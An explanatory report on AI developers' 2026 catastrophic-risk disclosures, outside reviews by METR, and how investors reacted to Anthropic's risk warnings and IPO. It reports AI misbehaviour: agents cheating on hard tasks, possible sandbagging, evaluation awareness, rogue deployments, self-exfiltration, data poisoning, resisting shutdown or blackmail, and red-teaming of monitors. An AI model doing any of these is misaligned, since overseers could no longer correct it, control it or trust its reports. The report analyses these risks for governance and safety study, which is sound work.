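Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 is 186 pages long and covers the period up to 15 July. It grades the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models, from automated research and development (R&D), and from chemical and biological weapons. It gives no combined figure and no grade for cyberattacks.

The misalignment grade concerns a model that uses its access inside an organisation to tamper with systems or decisions, for example by altering the results of safety research. It covers Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model, called Model 2, that was slightly more capable overall. Anthropic reached the grade in four steps:

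1. It listed eight ways this could happen, such as planting hidden flaws in code, poisoning the training data of later models, or a model copying itself to outside computers.
2. It divided misalignment into the kind it had already observed and two kinds it might have missed.
3. For each kind, it judged how likely the problem was to exist, how much harm it would do, and how likely safeguards were to fail. Multiplying the three gives the expected harm.
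4. It argued that other routes to catastrophe, and misalignment that somebody creates on purpose, add little.

| Kind of misalignment | Chance that it exists | Harm if unchecked | Chance that safeguards fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already observed | High | Low | Low |
| Unknown, severe, in most situations | Very low | Not graded | Somewhat low |
| Unknown, severe, only in certain situations | Low expected harm overall | (graded together) | Low |

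The overall grade was "low", up from "very low" in February, although Anthropic noted that the evidence could still plausibly support "very low".

Much of the argument depends on the premise that models are unlikely to be able to plan and act against their developer without leaving signs. If that is true, the fact that Anthropic has seen no severe misalignment is good evidence that there is none. Anthropic pointed out that earlier models trained in similar ways had shown none. It had also deliberately trained some models to be misaligned and found the misalignment easy to spot. It was less sure of that second argument after OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face. It also conceded that a model quietly working below its ability would be hard to detect. It had not yet reviewed the transcripts of a cybersecurity incident involving Mythos 5 and the UK AI Security Institute.

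Because the grades are words, two readers can get very different totals from them. One reader might take "very low" to mean 0.1 percent and "somewhat low" to mean 10 percent, while another takes them to mean 2 and 40 percent. If severe misalignment always caused a catastrophe when safeguards failed, the first reader would put the risk in the table's second row at 0.01 percent. The second reader would put it at 0.8 percent, 80 times as high.

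A grade can also be wrong because of something the developer hasn't noticed. Anthropic uses filters to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, these filters failed to run on contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026. The February report came out during that period. After Anthropic found the failure, it retroactively worsened its grade for known types of chemical and biological weapon, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

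### Levels, grades and the law

OpenAI and Google DeepMind mostly report whether a model has reached an ability level they defined in advance. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels, High and Critical, for biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves itself. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a severe risk without extra safeguards, and alert thresholds below them.

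Outsiders can check these results more easily than Anthropic's grades, which rely on many more judgements. But unlike the grades, the results don't take into account how well the safeguards work. None of the three companies publishes a probability that its own models will cause a catastrophe.

The law does not require developers to publish a numerical risk estimate. California's SB 53 makes large developers publish a safety framework and summarize their assessment of catastrophic risk with each new frontier model. SB 53 covers risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single incident. It forbids materially false or misleading statements about these risks but lets developers choose how to express the risks. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes a similar approach.

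The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks. Developers can show compliance by following a code of practice, which calls for estimates of both the probability and the severity of harm but allows a word such as "moderate" instead of a number. Developers send the full assessment to the European Commission's AI Office, and the public may get only a summary. Two developers could therefore follow all of these rules and still publish risk ratings that nobody can compare.

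### What outside reviewers found

METR has carried out most of the outside reviews. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it study the AI agents they used internally. METR wanted to know whether these agents could start a "rogue deployment", in which they run without their developer's knowledge or control. According to the summary in URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment* (2026), METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but could not have made it very robust.

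METR examined 44 incidents of misaligned behaviour. It found that 16 percent of the agents' successes on hard tasks involved cheating, and that monitoring systems caught more than 80 percent of bad behaviour in artificial scenarios. It did not assess whether agents could undermine human control indirectly. Each company could decide which of its non-public evidence METR disclosed, according to *METR's first Frontier Risk Report* (Backlist). Still, the study applied one method to four companies, which a developer cannot do in its own report.

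METR also disputed Anthropic's February grade of very low for the catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6 automating R&D. It concluded in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic had not adequately supported the grade. By August the grade was "low", and ai.rud.is thought Anthropic held it with less conviction than before, because models had reached the top of its best tests, which can no longer distinguish a strong model from a stronger one. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure.

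These reviews vary widely in depth. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the August report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review, though it made no redactions. Reviewers who see only the report can find weak arguments in it, but they would not have found the missing filters.

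METR studied research speed in much more depth. It spent about 11 weeks on Anthropic's internal data, from mid-August to late October, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes the findings at length. METR had test scores for unreleased models, figures on training and computing power, staff surveys and about 15 interviews. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Using only the growth in benchmark scores, it estimated 1.9 times as fast (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

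METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration and attributed most of it to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR's best guess for AI's share is about 80 percent.

### An estimate just below the threshold

Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling in the speed of AI progress as a threshold, and its promises to delay depend partly on whether the company has crossed that threshold. In the public version of its August report, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that the overall speed-up might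 plausibly have exceeded two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the private indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

Both descriptions of 1.97 are true, but they would lead a rival to expect different things from Anthropic. NDTV quotes METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but thought the company had plausibly crossed its threshold by then. The review therefore supported the grade more than the statement about the threshold, and a rival would need an accurate threshold statement to predict whether Anthropic will slow down. In November, Anthropic stated in its share prospectus that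 it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

The estimates also depend on the choice of baseline. Anthropic's threshold is double the pace from before AI helped with research, while METR compared the current pace with the pace in a period ending in October 2025. If AI was already speeding up research in that period, double METR's baseline is more than double Anthropic's.

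Readers can't check most of this themselves. METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give others a roadmap for going faster.

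That is a reasonable worry, but it leaves rivals relying on METR's judgement, and METR's staff disagreed about some of the findings. METR takes no payment from the companies for its reviews, but it depends on them for access.

The estimate could also be too high, because it concerns tasks that a computer can grade, and real research is messier. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks greatly overstate what AI can do in practice. He cites OpenAI's internal data showing that the length of real tasks AI could complete with 80 percent success grew much more slowly from June to October than well-known forecasts implied. In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Anthropic may be accelerating faster than its rivals, but the companies use different measures,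 so readers can't tell from the published figures.

### When a model suspects a test

Even an evaluator with full access mostly sees how a model behaves in tests. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, examined a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), it reported that the model considered it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, the results will understate how often it misbehaves in real use.

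A simple calculation shows how much information this could cost. If a model behaves well in all of *n* independent tests, the evaluator can be 95 percent confident that it misbehaves at a rate below

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

After 1,000 clean tests, this limit is 0.3 percent. But if the model showed signs of suspecting a test in 960 of them, only the other 40 are evidence of how it behaves when it suspects nothing, and for 40 tests the limit is about 7 percent. At that rate, the evaluator would need 25,000 tests to get back to 0.3 percent. Even that assumes the model suspected nothing in the 4 percent of tests where it showed no sign of suspicion, and it may have suspected some of those too.

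This is a worst case, because a model can consider that it might be in a test and still behave as it otherwise would. If it is just as suspicious in real use, its good behaviour in tests may carry over. Tests could also overstate the risk, since a model that thinks a scenario is an exercise may act more recklessly than it would with real systems. Developers can study records of real use as well, where they have them.

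In August, Anthropic argued that its alignment tests were robust to evaluation awareness. The institute's finding concerns a later model and does not refute that. But the "low" grade depends on the claim that tests would reveal any severe misalignment, which is harder to argue for a model that so often suspects it is being tested.

### Probabilities of different events

The best-known probabilities come from individuals, surveys and scenarios, not from company reports, and they range from below 1 percent to 75 percent. They differ partly because people disagree about the danger, and partly because the figures refer to different events over different periods.

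Hubinger's figure is one of the clearer ones. He puts the chance of AI killing all humans "within the next decade" at more than 10 percent, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*.

Grace and colleagues surveyed AI researchers in 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The median respondent gave a 5 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, within 100 years. The median was also 5 percent among other respondents, whose question had no time limit. A third group considered only cases in which people are unable to control advanced AI, and their median was 10 percent. A narrower event can't be more likely than a broader one that includes it, so the wording alone can apparently double the median estimate.

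*Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger et al., 2023) describes a 2022 forecasting tournament in which the median AI expert gave AI a 3 percent chance of causing human extinction by 2100. The median among superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions on shorter-term questions, was 0.38 percent. These forecasts predate most of the recent progress in AI.

Gan uses the AI Futures Project's 75 percent figure as the chance of a catastrophic failure or a loss of control over AI, neither of which would necessarily kill everyone. The figure applies only if a takeoff happens, and it covers only the takeoff itself, which in the project's worked example is 18 months of full-speed development.

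The last column of the table converts each figure into the constant hazard rate that would produce it.

| Whose figure | Event | Period | Probability | Hazard rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | AI kills all humans | Next decade | Above 10% | Above 0.011 |
| AI researchers in the survey | Extinction or similar loss of power | 100 years | 5% | 0.0005 |
| AI experts in the tournament | Extinction caused by AI | To 2100 | 3% | 0.0004 |
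| Superforecasters | Extinction caused by AI | To 2100 | 0.38% | 0.00005 |
| AI Futures Project scenario | Catastrophic failure or loss of control | 18-month takeoff | 75% | 0.92 |

Hubinger's rate is more than 200 times that of the superforecasters, so they disagree even allowing for the four years between their estimates. The 75 percent scenario is easier to reconcile with his figure. Someone who accepted that scenario and saw a 20 percent chance of a full-speed takeoff within the decade would put the chance of losing control in this way at 15 percent. If everyone died in two-thirds of those cases, the chance of extinction would be 10 percent.

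A constant rate is also misleading if the danger rises as AI improves. In Gan's version of the scenario, three-quarters of the cumulative hazard falls in the last three months. The chance of a catastrophe is about 29 percent over the first 15 months and, if none has happened by then, about 65 percent over the last three. A single probability for the whole period doesn't show that developers could still avoid most of the danger by stopping after 15 months.

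### What can be scored

Forecasters are well calibrated if events they rate 10 percent likely happen about 10 percent of the time. Checking this takes many forecasts, but extinction can happen only once and would leave nobody to check the forecasts against it.

Survival is also weak evidence about whether an estimate was accurate. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that the chance of extinction over a decade is 10 percent or 0.1 percent. After a decade without extinction, the probability they assign to the higher figure should fall only from 50 to about 47 percent, because survival was very likely in both cases.

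Forecasts of research speed can be checked against results. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* quotes the results of a METR trial in which 16 experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks, with AI tools allowed on a random selection of them. Before starting, the programmers predicted that the tools would cut the time needed by 24 percent, and afterwards they believed the tools had cut it by 20 percent. The tools had actually made them 19 percent slower.

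The trial used now-outdated tools from early 2025, but it is still a reason not to rely on staff surveys to measure a speed-up. More recent errors have been underestimates. According to thezvi, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and METR's team had not expected a substantial one. So rivals could not apply a simple correction to such forecasts.

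Anthropic has begun to publish other figures that people could forecast and check. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI R&D work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. An automatic monitor checked more than a billion decisions by AI agents that month and blocked about one in 47,000. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* says Anthropic acknowledged that there are no standard methods and that using AI to grade AI's work is dangerous.

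The count of blocked decisions, about 21,000 in a month, does not by itself measure risk, because it may include false alarms and omits any dangerous actions the monitor missed. If every block was justified and the monitor caught 80 percent of dangerous actions, about 5,000 got through. Outsiders can test the catch rate by attacking the monitor. METR did this at Anthropic in March 2026 and, with a Redwood Research employee, at OpenAI in October, and found new weaknesses both times. A developer could publish its expected catch rate before such a test and be scored on it afterwards.

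Risk estimates for rare events take longer to check. Suppose a developer puts the chance of a model escaping its test environment at 1 percent a month, when it is really 5 percent. The developer would have a 54 percent chance of getting through a year without an escape, so a year without one would not show that the estimate was wrong. If four developers with the same true risk counted escapes in the same way, the chance that all four would get through the year without one would be only 9 percent.

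A good record of predicting escapes would still leave much of the risk estimate unchecked. Two developers could both correctly expect two escapes a year, yet one might think that one escape in 50 leads to catastrophe, while the other thinks that one in 50,000 does. Their estimates of the yearly risk would be about 4 percent and 0.004 percent.

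## How do investors respond to disclosed risk?

Rivals read a developer's risk estimate to learn how dangerous the race is, but investors mostly want to know how much of that danger would lead to a loss on their investment.

### What investors can do

Investors who think a developer is taking too much risk can refuse it new money, sell their shares in it, lend to it on worse terms, or press it to change.

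Selling is the easiest of these responses and has the least effect. Anthropic offered 980 million shares at $83 each when it listed on the stock market in November 2026, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic closes its first session at $97.17*. Buyers paid about $79.4 billion to Anthropic for new shares and about $2 billion to existing shareholders. On the first day of trading, investors traded 857 million shares for at least $92.72 each, so buyers paid sellers more than $79 billion. Anthropic received none of that money, so an early backer who sold all their shares that day in protest would have taken no cash from the company.

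Heavy selling can make later fundraising more expensive, but perhaps not by much. If Anthropic's offering had been priced a fifth lower, the company would have had to issue about 1.2 billion new shares instead of 956 million to raise the same $79.4 billion. The extra shares would have reduced the existing owners' combined stake by a little over 1 percentage point.

Investors who refuse to fund a developer reduce its capital only if nobody else replaces their money. Investors placed orders for roughly $500 billion of Anthropic's shares, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's Cash Pile Tops Amazon And Nvidia Combined After Record IPO*. The offering was $81.3 billion, so Anthropic could have lost about five-sixths of that demand and still sold every share. The true margin was probably smaller, since investors often ask for more shares than they want when they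 expect to receive only some of them. A boycott would have been more likely to work against a developer that was struggling to raise money.

Lenders can charge more interest or ask for better collateral. Each extra percentage point on a $10 billion loan costs the borrower $100 million a year. They could also write a safety condition into the loan, such as a higher rate if an outside evaluator gives the developer a worse risk grade. But debt can make it harder for a developer to slow down. Ipek Ozkardeskaya, an analyst at the bank Swissquote, points out in The Straits Times' *Global AI stocks tumble as industry's biggest names sound the alarm* that leases, debt and power contracts remain even if demand for computing grows more slowly than expected. A developer with large fixed payments might keep racing because it needs the revenue.

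Shareholders need votes to press for change, and one special share, which has no claim on profits, gives Anthropic's founders 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters. Even if every other shareholder voted for a slower pace, the founders could outvote them. The industrial partners that bought another $26 billion of shares in a private sale generally have no votes. Investors could have demanded different terms before they bought, but Anthropic had little reason to agree because so many others wanted to buy.

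### Which dangers affect a share price

Suppose everyone believes there is a 10 percent chance that AI will kill all humans within a year. If that happens, a share in an AI developer that would otherwise be worth $100 will be worth nothing, but so will a government bond. An investor who sold the share to buy the bond would therefore be no safer. The table compares this with dangers that would not affect the bond's value.

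| A 10 percent chance of | Expected value of the share | Expected value of the bond | Share's value compared with the bond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | $90 | $90 | Unchanged |
| A law that halves the developer's value | $95 | $100 | 5% lower |
| Lawsuits that bankrupt the developer | $90 | $100 | 10% lower |

If there is a 10 percent chance that slower AI development will cut a chipmaker's value by 30 percent, its shares should be worth 3 percent less. People who expected the world to end might save less and spend more, which would lower the price of all investments. But that would not make a dangerous developer's shares cheaper than a safe one's.

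Shareholders also bear only part of the cost of a catastrophe that most people survive, because they can't lose more than they invested. Anthropic was worth about $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of trading. If it had a 1 percent chance of causing $20 trillion of damage, the expected damage would be $200 billion, but its shareholders' expected loss would be at most $17.5 billion, or about 9 percent of that.

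Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, describe the value of a risky investment as

*E*(*X*) − *λ* × *σ*(*X*),

where *E*(*X*) is the expected return, *σ*(*X*) measures how uncertain the return is, and *λ* is how much the investor dislikes uncertainty. Harm to other people enters this formula only if somebody adds it to the investor's costs. The effect of any disclosure also depends on the investor's mood. Take a project with an expected return of $20 million and a typical deviation of $30 million. It is worth $5 million to an investor whose *λ* is 0.5, and $14 million to one whose *λ* is 0.2. Tomei and colleagues think *λ* is low during periods of excitement about AI, which is when a warning would be most needed.

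One proposal is insurance, which would make developers pay for the risks they impose on others. An insurer has to estimate the risk to set a premium, and a developer can then save money by becoming safer. This could work for moderate losses, such as those from a damaging cyberattack. But Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover the largest losses, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

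### A broad fund and a single large bet

A fund that owns a small share of every company has more reason to want developers to hold back than an investor with most of its money in one developer. Suppose developers A and B are each worth $1 trillion and all other companies together are worth $98 trillion. If A races, its value rises by 20 percent, partly because it takes customers from B, whose value falls by 15 percent. Racing also adds a 0.5 percent chance of a disaster that wipes out A and B and lowers the value of all other companies by 20 percent.

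| Expected change from A's racing | Broad fund that owns 1% of everything | Backer with $10 billion in A alone |
|---|---|---|
| Holding in A | +$1.94 billion | +$1.94 billion |
| Holding in B | −$1.54 billion | – |
| Everything else | −$0.98 billion | – |
| Total | −$0.58 billion | +$1.94 billion |

A fund that owns shares in both developers would like A to hold back even if B doesn't disclose any risk. It also doesn't mind much if customers move from one developer to the other. That makes broad funds the most natural source of pressure for joint restraint, although the founders' control of Anthropic limits their influence there.

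Some large investors have further reasons to prefer faster AI development. Nvidia agreed to buy about $10 billion of Anthropic's shares, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic's IPO is about six times oversubscribed*. It also makes the leading AI chips and sells them to the developers, so slower development would reduce its sales. SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor, expected its total investment in OpenAI to approach $65 billion by October 2026 and had borrowed heavily to pay for its AI investments.

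*The AI investment race* (2026), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation of central banks, suggests that such backers collectively spend too much even by financial standards. It models companies competing for a few dominant positions and estimates that they invest about 1.5 times the efficient amount, for example $900 billion when $600 billion would be efficient. Investors as a group could therefore gain from a slower race, but each would want the company it backs to win.

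### The market fall of 14 September 2026

Over the weekend of 12 and 13 September 2026, Amodei called for a slower pace of AI development, and Altman and Musk agreed. AI shares fell around the world the following Monday. News reports gave different figures for the same shares because some reports came out while markets were still open.

| | During the day | At the close |
|---|---|---|
| SoftBank | Down as much as 13.2% | Down 10.7% |
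| Nvidia | Down as much as 4.3% | Down 3.4% |
| Philadelphia chip index | Down 6% in early trading | Down 5.9% |
| S&P 500, an index of large US companies | Down 0.6% at its low | Down 0.5% |

The closing figures for Nvidia and the chip index come from a Reuters report in The Standard, *Wall Street ends down, calls for AI slowdown pummel chipmakers*. Mint's *SoftBank share price tumbles 14%* gives SoftBank's closing price as ¥5,839, down from ¥6,540. The headline's 14 percent doesn't match the article's lowest price for the day, ¥5,678, which is a fall of 13.2 percent. The intraday lows for Nvidia and the S&P 500 come from Mint's *US market crash*.

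An investor with $10 billion in SoftBank would have lost about $1.07 billion that day, while a fund with $10 billion spread across the S&P 500 would have lost about $50 million. More stocks in the S&P 500 rose than fell (Choe, 2026, *AI stocks drop, but the rest of Wall Street holds steadier*, Associated Press). Software companies that had been losing value to AI competitors recovered, with Autodesk up 7.8 percent and Adobe up 5.3 percent. The cybersecurity companies CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Okta rose by 12 to 14 percent (dpa-AFX, 2026, *ROUNDUP/Aktien New York Schluss*).

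Becoming more afraid of extinction would have given investors no reason to buy Adobe. The pattern fits a narrower expectation, that developers would buy fewer chips and compete less fiercely with software companies, while cyberattacks would increase. The prospect of restraint probably moved prices more than the danger that Amodei gave as the reason for it.

Even that effect is hard to isolate. The yield on 10-year US government bonds passed 5 percent that morning for the first time in nearly three years, and investors expected the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, to raise interest rates two days later. Higher yields and interest rates both make data centres more expensive to build. SoftBank's investors had another reason to sell, because Altman had also said that OpenAI would not list its shares in 2026. In June, a newspaper report that OpenAI might delay its listing brought SoftBank's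 shares down 12.5 percent in a day, according to Fujita in *Japan's Nikkei ends 4% lower as SoftBank tanks*. That fall was bigger than the one in September, even though it did not follow a call for a slowdown.

Prices recovered within about two weeks. The chip index was down 6 percent at 11,114.65 on 14 September, according to 每日经济新闻's *费城半导体指数跌6%，报11114.65点* (2026), so it must have closed near 11,820 on the previous trading day. 每日经济新闻's *费城半导体指数日内跌2%* (2026) puts it at 12,433 during trading on 23 September, about 5 percent higher than before the fall. Nvidia's shares closed at $210.96 on 14 September, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel*. NDTV Profit's *Chips Signal Wall Street Recovery?* puts them at $230.40 before trading began on 29 September, also about 5 percent above their level before the warnings.

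Analysts gave two main explanations for the recovery. Mint's *Chip stocks surge* reports that they still expected heavy spending on data centres. Kurschat (2026), in *Chip-Rally nimmt Fahrt auf*, credits the recovery mostly to lower oil prices and bond yields, and thinks new warnings could interrupt it. In the week to 16 October, the chip index fell 11.4 percent, nearly twice as much as on 14 September. CNA's *US chip stocks rise after steepest weekly selloff in months* attributes that fall to inflation and to doubts about whether spending on AI would pay off. After that fall, the index was up 57 percent for the year, about where it had closed on 14 September.

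A small, brief fall could mean that investors thought a slowdown would be harmful but unlikely. Suppose a real slowdown would cut the value of chipmakers by 40 percent, and that the warnings explain 5 points of the fall in the chip index. Investors would then have raised their estimate of the chance of a slowdown by about 12.5 percentage points. Many doubted that it would happen. According to the same Straits Times article, Deutsche Bank found it hard to imagine companies stepping back voluntarily while their rivals pushed ahead. Timothy Arcuri of the bank UBS saw a significant new risk for chipmakers but did not expect a massive slowdown.

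Lenders still backed SoftBank. *SoftBank slides as it borrows $11.87bn more for OpenAI* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that SoftBank had secured $11.87 billion to invest in OpenAI, above its $10 billion target. The news came out only a day after the fall, so the lenders may have decided before the warnings.

### What Anthropic told its investors

A company that sells shares to the public in the United States must publish a prospectus that describes the risks to buyers. Anthropic's prospectus, filed on 26 October 2026, devotes 93 of its 335 pages to these risks. It warns that highly advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that models could resist being shut down or resort to blackmail. News reports based on an earlier, leaked draft give different page counts, such as 80 of 261 in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk'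 to humans in its IPO filing*.

The risk section of Anthropic's IPO prospectus has about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). Length isn't a reliable measure of danger, however, since the quantum computing company Quantinuum used 50,400 words.

Much of the section describes danger to people as danger to the business. For example, it says that models could develop too quickly for Anthropic to put safety measures in place, which could lead to incidents, regulation and damage to its reputation. A serious accident at another developer could have similar effects, according to passages quoted in Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. The law requires this because a prospectus is supposed to tell buyers how they could lose money. But a warning that something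 could happen doesn't tell them how likely it is. Companies also have a legal reason to list every danger they can think of, because investors who were warned will find it harder to sue.

The leaked draft described safety research as "resource-intensive" with unclear returns, but gave no figure for Anthropic's spending on it. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* adds that Anthropic had recently estimated that safety work took about 6 percent of the computing power it used for AI research, based on one week in July. A figure like that, published regularly, could be more useful to investors than more warnings.

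In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, Mowshowitz (2026) found that Anthropic plays down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. Except for admitting outside evaluators, Anthropic presents pacing as something the whole industry would have to do. It also tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't succeed in using AI to build better AI. A company can face legal claims over false statements in a prospectus, so rivals have reason to take these passages seriously. The passages could make a rival less confident that Anthropic would hold back alone, whatever its safety reports suggested.

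The warnings did not deter investors. Anthropic raised its price above its initial range and still received orders for far more shares than it was selling. On 19 November, its shares closed 17 percent above the offer price, a day when the S&P 500 fell by more than 2 percent, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever*. That day, Amodei promised that the company would pace its training and releases for "as long as is necessary" and would not give in to business pressure, as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*.

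Investors may have believed the danger was real and invested anyway. They had heard these warnings for years, so little in the prospectus was new to them except the financial results, which showed quarterly revenue growing from $1.4 billion to $17 billion within a year. Even an investor who believed every warning could expect to do well if humanity survived. Still, the sale is some evidence against the idea that disclosing an extreme risk is enough to make investors withdraw their money.

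### What other companies report

Before Anthropic's listing, most public filings about AI came from companies that use it or supply its developers. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) collected 7,856 such filings by 1,741 companies between November 2022 and September 2025. All were 8-K forms, which US companies use to announce important events between their regular reports. A language model, GPT-5 nano, classified the tone of the 7,440 filings that had enough text.

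| Tone | Filings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 4,952 | 66.6% |
| Negative | 1,367 | 18.4% |
| Neutral | 1,121 | 15.1% |

Most of the filings concerned contracts, partnerships and financial results, and few mentioned safety. That lack of safety news is more informative than the filings' positive tone, since a company may simply have good news and a small language model will have misclassified some filings. Annual reports mention AI risks more often, but Strauss and colleagues cite research that found these passages superficial.

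They propose that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, require companies to report serious AI incidents on the same form. The proposal is modeled on a 2023 rule that gives companies four business days to report a cyberattack once they decide it is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would care about it. Such a rule would produce evidence about real events, which investors can compare and check more easily than a general warning. But it would leave a large gap, because a company could decide that an incident wasn't material to investors even if it was an important sign of danger to everyone. For example, a model might escape its test environment but do no damage and have no effect on the company's profits.

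Strauss and colleagues also wanted to make it harder for large companies to avoid these duties by staying private. OpenAI and Anthropic were both private in 2025. Anthropic has since listed its shares and become subject to the duties, but OpenAI has not.

### The closest precedent: bank stress tests

Bank supervisors have already tried publishing risk figures to influence investors. In early 2009, during the financial crisis, investors couldn't tell which US banks were close to failure. The Federal Reserve and other supervisors estimated how much each of the 19 largest would lose if the recession became much worse. On 7 May they published each bank's estimated losses on several types of loan and the extra capital it needed. These losses totaled about $600 billion over two years. Ten of the banks needed about $75 billion more capital, including $34 billion for Bank of America. They had six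 months to raise it, and the government promised to supply whatever private investors would not.

Economists have measured how investors respond to disclosures with event studies, which compare a share's movement after an announcement with the movement expected from the overall market. If a bank's shares usually move as much as the market, and they fall by 5 percent on a day when the market falls by 1 percent, economists attribute the other 4 points to the announcement. Peristiani, Morgan and Savino (2010), in *The Information Value of the Stress Test and Bank Opacity*, found that investors had largely worked out in advance which banks would need capital, but not how much. Banks whose shortfalls were larger than expected lost value compared with the others. So investors learned something from the stress test figures that they would not have learned from a list of passes and failures.

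Candelon and Sy (2015), in *How Did Markets React to Stress Tests?*, compared American and European tests. The 2009 American test raised the tested banks' share prices considerably, while a European test in 2011 lowered them. The European test passed Dexia, a Franco-Belgian bank that needed a rescue within three months. Publishing figures was evidently not enough to calm investors who doubted the test or saw no plan for the banks that did badly.

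*Should Banks' Stress Test Results Be Disclosed?* (Goldstein and Sapra, 2014) explains why the same kind of disclosure can prevent a run or start one. As in Morris and Shin's model, lenders who worry about what other lenders will do may react too strongly to a published figure. Disclosure can also stop strong banks from supporting weak ones.

Suppose there are ten banks that lenders can't tell apart. A sound bank can repay $110 on average for every $100 it borrows, and a weak one $80. Lenders want at least $100 back.

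| Weak banks | Average repayment | Who gets loans if nothing is published | Who gets loans if results are published |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 10 | $104 | All ten | The eight sound banks |
| 5 of 10 | $95 | None | The five sound banks |

In calm times, publication starts a run on two banks that would otherwise have kept their funding, but in a crisis it rescues five. Goldstein and Sapra conclude that disclosure is worthwhile overall because it makes the financial system more stable, but they warn that banks may choose worse investments to look good in the test. A developer could likewise train its models to do well on published safety tests without making them safer.

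The comparison with AI fails first because the estimates measure different things. Supervisors estimated the 19 banks' own losses in dollars, using the same scenario for each. Investors cared about those losses and could later compare the forecasts with what happened. AI risk estimates mostly concern harm to others rather than the developer's own losses, and methods differ between developers.

Another difference is that a bank with a shortfall could become safer by raising money, and most of the ten such banks did so from private investors. The 2009 test therefore succeeded by bringing capital into the riskiest banks, whereas publishing AI risk estimates is meant to help move capital out of the riskiest developers. More money would make a dangerous developer safer only if the developer spent it on safety.

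Shareholders can't start a run on a developer the way lenders can on a bank. When lenders refuse to renew their loans, a bank must find the cash at once, but a developer doesn't have to pay back its shareholders. Anthropic had about $237 billion in cash and similar assets after its listing. Companies that borrow to build data centres are more exposed. In November 2026 investors sold both the shares and the bonds of one of them, CoreWeave, according to The News International's *Anthropic IPO demand exceeds available shares multiple times*, which links the sales to rising interest rates and doubts about AI spending. If a risk figure set off a similar sell-off, computing would become harder to obtain, and developers with little cash would be hurt first, whether or not their models were dangerous.

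## What happened after the warnings of September 2026?

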